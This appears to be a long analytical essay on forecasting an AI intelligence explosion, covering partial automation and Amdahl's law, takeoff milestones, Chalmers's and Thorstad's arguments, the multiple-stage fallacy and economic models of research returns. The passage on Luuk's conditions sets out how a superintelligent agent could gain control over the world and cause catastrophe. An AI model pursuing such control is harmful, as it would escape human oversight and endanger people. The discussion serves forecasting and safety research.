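If half of a 100-hour project is coding and AI makes coding 100 times as fast, the coding takes half an hour and the whole project takes 50.5 hours, about twice as fast as before. If AI gives the same 100-fold gain on 90 of the hours, the project takes 10.9 hours, about nine times as fast as before.

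| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 3 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 50 |

Using AI to make 90% of the work three times as fast speeds up progress more than using it to make half of the work almost instantaneous. A company could therefore gain more from moderate help with everything than from perfect automation of coding. To match the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to the superhuman coder, AI would have to make 90% of the work nine times as fast if people did the other 10% at their old pace.

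The formula expresses Amdahl's law, so the work that AI leaves unchanged limits the overall speed-up. To reach a multiplier of 250, the forecasters' figure for the superintelligent AI researcher, AI would have to speed up at least 99.6% of the work. Partial automation looks like a good substitute for the first stage but a poor one for the later stages.

But the formula counts only time, not how much researchers learn from each experiment, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't accept it as a limit. If running experiments took half of the researchers' time and got no faster, choosing better experiments could still more than double the speed of progress. The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another, but a researcher can plan the next experiment while AI programs the current one.

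Other omissions make it too optimistic. Faster workers share the same chips, so the wait for experiments may grow, and somebody has to check what the AI produces. Later improvements may also be harder to find than earlier ones, in which case more automation might only keep progress from slowing down. The policy writer Dean Ball gave both sides of this last point in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. Sceptics note that each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, can take ten times as much computing power as the one before. Optimists answer that plenty of easy improvements remain, and cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that human researchers make a single company's algorithms about four times as efficient each year.

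Ball did not expect AI research to become automated in "one recognizably discrete event", and thought the process had in some sense begun. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that when AI becomes more useful for AI research, later milestones are closer partly because that AI speeds up the work towards them.

Some models of takeoff have no separate coding stage. As Astral Codex Ten explained, Tom Davidson's 2023 model tracks the share of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, that AI can do. Any milestone in such a model is a chosen point in that share's growth. In Davidson's model, the share rises from 20% to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

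### Abilities that arrive out of order

AI doesn't improve at every skill at the same rate. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), by July leading systems had surpassed human experts on a wide range of well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. People were still better at staying reliable over long projects, producing new ideas, judging how confident to be and learning from few examples. Their advantage in producing new ideas has since weakened. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which most people would have ranked among the highest intellectual achievements. AI may master running a long, messy project without supervision later than this, even though it sounds much less impressive.

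AI's coding ability is uneven. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) found that systems which did well on familiar software tasks scored only about 37–39% on tests that required new research code. They also did worse when they had to design a meaningful experiment, reproduce a vaguely described method or judge whether a result was important. These scores date from May 2026 and will have risen since. The unevenness matters more than the scores themselves, because an AI could automate most of a software company's coding while struggling with the code that AI research needs.

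The superhuman AI researcher must have every skill of the best human researcher, so it can arrive only once the slowest of those skills has developed. Coding is one of them, so uneven progress across skills cannot put this milestone ahead of the superhuman coder. But a late-stage skill can bring benefits early. If AI became excellent at choosing experiments while its programs still needed repair, people could repair them, and research would speed up before AI reached either milestone.

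Unevenness could also change the larger sequence, in which AI automates AI research before the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most other work first. In discussing this argument, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that research takes broad abilities but still expected it to be automated early, because AI companies want to automate it first, already have the data and need only intellectual skills for it. Coding was also among the first jobs that AI changed a great deal. This is decent evidence about coding but weaker evidence about the rest of research, where success is much harder to measure.

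### A new learning method

Merging, partial automation and uneven progress could all happen with today's methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) wrote that he doesn't believe large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to eventually discover a different method, closer to the way the human brain learns, and superintelligence to follow with very little warning.

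Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He sees the cortex as a single, fairly uniform learning system whose design has to fit into a small genome and had little time to evolve after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, and that language models don't have it.

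Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. That research would last two years at most. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but imitation gives them little help in going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its developers would therefore have solved almost every problem by the time it was useful, and further training would carry it past human level. A single training run might take it from unremarkable to superintelligent. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

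This route has no separate stage of automated coding or automated research, and it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement is the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. In staged forecasts, the difficulty is high and rising, but AI workers make the effort rise even faster. Byrnes assumes the difficulty drops sharply after the discovery, so ordinary human effort is enough. If an intelligence explosion has to come from AI building better AI, this would be superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. AI would become good at AI research only near the end, when it could at most shorten an already short period.

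People who expect continuous progress have a general reply, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. The change he expects is still fast, though more gradual than a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

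Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, though he lists a few, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Speed, size and copying might make up for an AI's weaknesses well before it reached human level, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if something held the new method back for years after it had become impressive, and he cannot see what that would be.

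One candidate is efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain. It would then be an expensive system in a large data centre, better than people at some research tasks and worse at others, and developers would spend years making it cheaper. They might also combine it with language models. Either development would bring back a period in which AI did part of AI research, but not necessarily the stages of *AI 2027*, because Christiano's argument implies that weaker versions will come first, not that one of them will be an automated coder.

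In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander agreed with Byrnes that a new method could come soon but didn't expect a jump. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years had passed since the design behind language models appeared, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important breakthrough within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of a breakthrough as important as that reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander thought companies would turn to a new method only when language models stopped improving, and that progress would then continue from the same place at about the same rate.

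Events since 2025 have made the jump less likely, though they haven't ruled it out. Byrnes predicted that language models would remain everyday research tools, like search engines. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have resisted billions of dollars of effort, and AI has since helped to prove it. METR estimated in November 2026 that most of Anthropic's faster progress came from AI's help. If a much better learning method exists, AI now has a reasonable chance of helping to find it, in which case the early stages would have helped cause the discovery. Byrnes disagrees with that prediction and adds that it would hardly matter to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

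### The best case for the ladder

These arguments don't apply to one group of milestones, because the later ones in that group include the earlier ones by definition. Those milestones can't be reached out of order, but they could be reached at the same time.

A better argument is that developers may need the earlier AI to build the later one. An AI can't learn research by managing a team of superhuman coders until those coders exist. Cheap coders could also run huge numbers of experiments, and an AI could learn research judgement from the results. There is also good reason to expect coding to come before judgement, because developers have enormous amounts of human-written code to train on and can test whether a program works, but have no comparable test for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

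Even so, this argument suggests that automated coding may well be required for a takeoff that lasts months, but not for one that lasts several years. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that, if the missing skills take no more computing power to train than coding did, human engineers could build the necessary exercises in one to four years. Automated coding would save most of that time. Weaker AI with human help might also produce all the working code developers need, even if it can't beat the best human coder at everything.

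### Six milestones based on removing people

Forecasters can avoid having to say which skill comes first by defining milestones by results. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed such a scheme on the blog Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared.

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines could still produce something, however slowly and badly. Farming has never reached this point. Tractors have made it far more productive, but without people they would stand still and the harvest would be zero.
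- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the industry down more than losing the people would. People might still be better at many of the tasks.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Cotra applied the three levels to both AI research and AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI, for a total of six milestones. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and wouldn't have been completely shocked to learn that it was already there. But her best guess was that a research company staffed only by AI would come to a halt within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year.

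Within one industry, the order of the levels follows from their definitions. Let H be the percentage of output lost if the people are removed, and A the percentage lost if the AI is removed. Parity means A is greater than H. Since A cannot be more than 100, H must then be less than 100, which is the definition of adequacy. Supremacy means H is below zero. If removing the AI would reduce output at all, A is above zero and therefore greater than H, so AI has also reached parity. As with coding and research, all three levels could still arrive on the same day.

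These milestones don't match those of *AI 2027*, and AI could reach the first milestone in either sequence without reaching the first in the other. Removing a superhuman coder with a multiplier of 5 would cut software progress by 80%. But if the coder couldn't decide which experiments to run, removing people would cut progress by 100%, so AI research would have reached neither parity nor adequacy. Conversely, a huge number of mediocre AI agents might keep research going slowly without people, reaching adequacy without a superhuman coder.

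Adequacy is also a poor warning sign. A company has no reason to hand its research over to AI that can barely do it, so nobody would run the test that would show whether AI had reached adequacy. Parity is easier to estimate, but a company would still have to work out how well it would do without its staff.

The definitions set no order between research and production. Cotra put research first because she expected it to produce AI systems that could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and run mines and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated whether AI could keep itself going and expand if every human died. Cotra considered this nearly imminent, while Lee thought AI might never be able to do it. If it never can, AI production will never reach adequacy, but an explosion that ran on software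 alone could still take place because people would go on making the chips.

### What 25 researchers expected

Researchers outside the AI Futures Project also describe a similar progression. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen of them described a path from coding to AI research, which Field and colleagues divided into three stages. In the first, AI tools speed up researchers who still supervise everything. In the second, AI handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction. In the third, AI carries out the whole research cycle.

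These stages differ in how much people do rather than in which skill AI has mastered, so they resemble partial automation more than a series of separate inventions. One company researcher came close to predicting that the milestones would merge, saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research. Another saw self-improvement as a gradual change that had already started, and objected to the idea that it is something "one day somebody will try".

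Participants disagreed most sharply about the gap after coding. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Another participant similarly proposed that a model must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before it can improve itself.

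When Field and colleagues asked which milestones would change people's minds, coding ability came up most often, with eight mentions. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others wanted a demonstration, such as an AI that trains a small model almost entirely by itself, or a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. A startup founder would watch for AI's abilities becoming less uneven, reasoning that a model cannot keep improving itself if it gets stuck wherever it is weak. That would be a serious obstacle for an AI working alone, but much less of one while people can cover its weak points.

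The study is better evidence of how researchers think than of what will happen. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, ten of whom they had found through personal connections and recommendations. Staff at AI companies see new systems first but also have reasons to believe in them, and some academics said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career. The participants may not have reached their shared view independently, since *AI 2027* had come out a few months before and the interviewers asked about it by name.

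## Does each added stage make the conclusion less likely?

Whether a long list of stages is a reason to doubt a forecast's final outcome depends on how the stages are connected and whether the outcome could come about another way. The list can look like a reason for doubt because each stage seems to add another chance for the forecast to fail.

### Three premises

Chalmers turned Good's argument into a short series of stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

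1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even a very slow takeoff would be consistent with the argument. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

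For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to simulate it. He also pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people ought to be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence but offers no easy way to produce more than that. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, because making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent. Developers can usually improve a learning algorithm, however, and Chalmers expected AI either to come from a method that can be improved in this way or to help people find one.

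The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because at 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

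These stages are less rigid than they look. Like the milestones of *AI 2027*, all three could arrive together. Chalmers added that a system far below human level could start the process if it could design better systems. He also showed that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to create more of itself and other abilities grow along with it.

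### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines might come close to human intelligence, but disputed that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. Ordinary exponential growth might not be enough for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, compared with just under 18 months in one of Bostrom's models.

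Thorstad considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim, which needs correspondingly strong evidence. Defenders can reply that growth has accelerated before, since some economists think that world output grew at an increasing rate for much of history. But Thorstad points to a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population until it reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. History therefore supports the view that growth can accelerate, but also the expectation that the acceleration will stop at some point.

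His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in the field fell eighteenfold over the same period. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

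There is good reason to expect each improvement to take more work than the last, but not necessarily more time. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies increased their research effort as fast as the problems got harder. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply the extra effort. If each doubling of AI's ability makes the next doubling take one and a half times as much work, but the better AI works twice as fast, the next doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If it needed two and a half times as much work, it would take a quarter longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models diminishing returns and still finds an explosion whenever the returns to research are above a threshold. Whether real returns are that high is uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that returns in software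 may be high enough, but describes it as inconclusive.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. Amdahl's law applies to self-improvement too, and better hardware needs mines, factories and a lot of energy. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. On the software side, computer scientists have been improving search methods and neural networks for decades, so there may be little left to gain. These objections are strong against a takeoff that lasts days but weaker against one that lasts years, which leaves time to build factories. They also don't show that the limits lie near human ability. As Chalmers observed, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

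The last objection is about how to measure intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of the reply is that a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another, as with chess ratings. Chalmers conceded that for any scale of intelligence on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. The objection therefore seriously weakens the proportionality thesis, which needs a scale. It weakens forecasts of how long research will take less, because they don't depend on the scale.

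Chalmers gave little direct evidence for the thesis. His main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can decide whether the result is a computer or "nothing of importance". Thorstad replied that this is a single observation, from a time when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, and that it cannot show that returns will stay high over many generations of machines. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. The first also applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI has been improving about twice as fast as before, which is much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing but is still a single observation.

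The answer depends a great deal on how far AI would have to go. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to critics such as Thorstad, argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that AI could credibly improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

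*AI 2027* falls in between. Its superintelligence is two steps above the best human professionals, which is much less than the distance from a mouse to a human. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the last gap went up to a million years of human research, so diminishing returns could still stop progress well short of superintelligence.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose a forecast has five stages, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the stages are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the whole forecast is unlikely even though each stage is likely.

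The stages of a technology are rarely independent, though. All five might depend on one fact, such as whether today's training methods can teach a machine good judgement. Either all five stages would then happen or none would, so the chance of all five is 80%, the same as the chance of any one. In general, the chance of every stage happening is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

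There may also be another way to reach the outcome. If the independent chain has a 33% chance of success and a separate route has a 20% chance, both fail 54% of the time (0.67 × 0.80), so the outcome has a 46% chance.

| Assumptions | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Five independent stages at 80% each | 33% |
| The same five stages, plus an independent route at 20% | 46% |
| First stage at 80%, then 95% for each later stage once the earlier ones have happened | 65% |
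| Five stages at 80% that stand or fall together | 80% |

The total is 46% only if the two routes are independent. It would be 33% if the second route could work only in cases where the first would too, and 53% if the two never worked in the same circumstances. A brain-like learning method and a chain of improvements to language models might fail for different scientific reasons, but a worldwide ban on training large models could stop both.

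Adding a stage doesn't always make a prediction less likely. "AI will become a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher" is exactly as likely as "AI will become a superhuman researcher", because a superhuman AI researcher is by definition also a superhuman coder. Requiring the coder to arrive a year earlier makes the full prediction less likely, but it doesn't make a superhuman researcher less likely unless the researcher could not arrive in any other way. A stage should lower someone's estimate for the outcome only if the outcome needs that stage and the estimate had not already allowed for it.

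### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had got through four of them. By Silver's figures, Trump had at most a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but his chance of winning the nomination was 75% on prediction markets.

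*Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to explain a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky named. A forecaster lists many stages that supposedly have to happen, gives each too low a probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The probabilities are often too low because forecasters forget what they would have learned from the earlier successes. A candidate who has already won several contests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. The forecaster may also have treated optional stages as required and ignored the other routes to the outcome.

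The 2% estimate may have been reasonable in August, and it is even consistent with 75% in March if Trump had less than a 3% chance of getting through the first four stages. Silver's mistake was to spread the doubt evenly over all six stages, when most of it belonged at the start.

Someone who doubts that today's methods can produce a superhuman AI researcher might put the chance of one at 20%, and the chance that superintelligence follows at 20% too, for a 4% chance of both. But if the AI researcher did arrive, one of the main reasons for doubt would have turned out to be wrong. The second estimate should be made assuming that this has happened and that huge numbers of these AI researchers are already at work. It could still be low if ideas become hard enough to find, but it needs its own argument.

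People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. If an outcome really has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99%. A cautious person who says 90% for each will get 35%. The multiplication is correct whenever the conditional probabilities are, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people should give up this style of reasoning. A useful check is to estimate the outcome directly as well, and look for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

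The opposite mistake is just as easy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone can make almost anything look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each one. Suppose there are ten independent routes to superintelligence, each with a true chance of 2%. The chance that at least one works is 18%. If someone guesses 8% for each, which still sounds modest, the result is 57%. People rarely do this calculation openly. More often, they say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to imagine a high number.

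### How both mistakes apply to AI 2027

The first mistake is easy to make with *AI 2027*. The story was developed by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next, and it includes particular AI systems, government decisions and a race with China. Even if each month's events had a 90% chance of following from the month before, a twelve-month story would have only a 28% chance of coming true. The real figure for such a detailed story must be far lower.

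Each added stage does make the full story less likely, and the forecasters never claimed otherwise. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to superintelligence, which could arrive without the race, with different companies in the lead, or several years later. The takeoff forecast also treats its stages as amounts of work, so a difficult stage usually delays the outcome instead of ruling it out. Dividing the same 118 years of human research into ten stages instead of three would not by itself increase the total.

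It is also a mistake to believe the story too readily. Choosing the most plausible next step every time produces a schedule in which very little goes wrong. A war over Taiwan, a tariff on chips or a strict new law might each be unlikely in a given year, but the chance that at least one such event causes a serious delay is much higher. Surprises can also speed things up, though usually by less. This is one reason the most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median.

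A forecast can also leave out a stage by assuming it happens. The AI Futures Project's recent dates, for example, assume that only technical difficulty slows companies down. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by some date on that assumption, and there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance would be 40%. Quoting the 50% without the assumption would ignore the possible slowdown and overstate the chance.

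Critics of fast takeoff have to be equally careful about what their conditions rule out. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions. A superintelligent agent must exist, have or quickly gain the knowledge it needs, and quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world. That control must make it capable of catastrophe, and the capability must then be misused. Luuk avoids the usual form of the fallacy by describing three routes through the conditions and not multiplying probabilities. Luuk argues instead that physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

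That is a good argument against an AI inventing powerful new physical technology in a few days. But "fast" here means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, so a year-long takeoff could happen without meeting Luuk's conditions. Luuk also accepts that the delays are much smaller in purely digital work, which includes most of the software research that *AI 2027* relies on. Luuk presents the six conditions as sufficient for a fast catastrophe, so even if one of them fails, a fast catastrophe might still happen another way.

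A football team might have a 60% chance of winning at home even though the most likely exact score, say 2–1, has a chance of only about 10%. Similarly, *AI 2027* could be very unlikely to come true as written even if superintelligence within a few years were likely.

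## Does the feedback loop have to cross a threshold?

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research. Economists who model an intelligence explosion usually compare these two effects with a single number. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more chips or researchers.

### The basic model

Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort so far. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R, so

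A = R^r.

With r = 1, doubling the total research makes the software twice as good. With r = 0.5, the total has to quadruple for the same gain. "Twice as good" means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so A measures efficiency rather than intelligence.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The research done each year is then proportional to A, so in suitable units R grows at rate A = R^r. Dividing by R gives the proportional growth rate, R^(r − 1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and R becomes infinite in finite time. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, R keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

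Doubling times give the same result. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the AI doing the work is twice as productive, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. For r = 1.3 that is 1.70 / 2, or about 0.85. For r = 0.7 it is 2.69 / 2, or about 1.35. If the first doubling takes six months, the times are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
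|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 4.3 years |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.3, the model then predicts infinitely many more doublings in the next eight months, so it has clearly stopped being realistic by the end of that period.

Values of r just above and just below 1 lead to completely different outcomes in the long run, but growth looks similar for years. The thousandfold gain takes 4.3 years at r = 1.05 and 5.9 years at r = 0.95. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where the effect may take many decades to show if feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth.

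### Evidence on r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) reviews the available evidence and concludes that automated research could be productive enough to overcome diminishing returns. That evidence comes from research done by people, and it also suggests that a fixed number of human researchers could not have sustained an acceleration. An explosion therefore depends on software progress increasing the supply of researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) notes that an earlier survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues also found sufficiently high returns possible, but from imperfect evidence that varied between fields.

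A rough way to estimate r is to compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, measured in logarithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. They also collected estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, some of which cover only pretraining, the main training run on huge amounts of data. Combined with their assumption about research effort, these estimates give very different values of r:

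| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues used the middle row, which puts r exactly at the threshold. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total effort is now quadrupling each year rather than tripling, the middle estimate of r falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

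The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 1. Better data on recent training runs would help a lot, but the companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power their models use.

### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model assumes that AI already does all the research. The economist Karthik Tadepalli dropped this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and separated two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research the AI does per chip on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

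Progress eventually stalls if AI only gets cheaper to run or only learns new tasks. In the first case, the tasks still left to people limit progress. In the second, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

With unlimited AI labour, the formula limits research to (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people could do alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can perform and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, automating half the tasks could speed up research at most sixfold, and automating 90% could speed it up at most nearly 370-fold. Amdahl's law gives limits of 2 and 10 because it allows no such substitution.

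Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimated 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and the speed of efficiency gains accounted for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

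In this model, an intelligence explosion can happen without AI ever automating every research task, if the share left to people shrinks towards zero fast enough. That share never reaches zero, but it would have to become very small.

The capability estimate is less solid than the efficiency estimate. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete and assumes a particular mathematical pattern for how many longer tasks remain. Tadepalli also considered only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training new models.

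### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A software explosion can continue on a fixed supply of chips if clever experimental design can make up for the shortage. Otherwise, the AI researchers will eventually spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce chips indefinitely, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research can be done, however much labour is available.

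An elasticity of substitution between chips and labour slightly below 1 would rule out endless acceleration, but could still allow a very large speed-up first. If chips and labour start out equally important, unlimited labour would only double research output at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it 16-fold at 0.8 and about 500-fold at 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace chips easily.

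They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. Testing an idea on a model close to the largest current size takes far more computing power than it did a few years ago. Although chips became cheaper, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. When they measured computing by the number of such experiments it could run, rather than by raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

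Both estimates rely on weak data. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a figure from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible large experiments constant over time, and they acknowledged that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. By that estimate, research used nine times as much computing power as final training runs, instead of a third as much.

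The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. It stayed well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu changed the years, used only DeepMind's data or tried a different statistical method, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price differently. They described the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, even though 0.89 is below the threshold of 1.

The data therefore can't show whether a limited supply of chips would stop a software explosion. Much depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treated the ability to learn from small experiments as fixed. If AI kept getting better at it, their second model would no longer imply a firm limit.

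### Generation time

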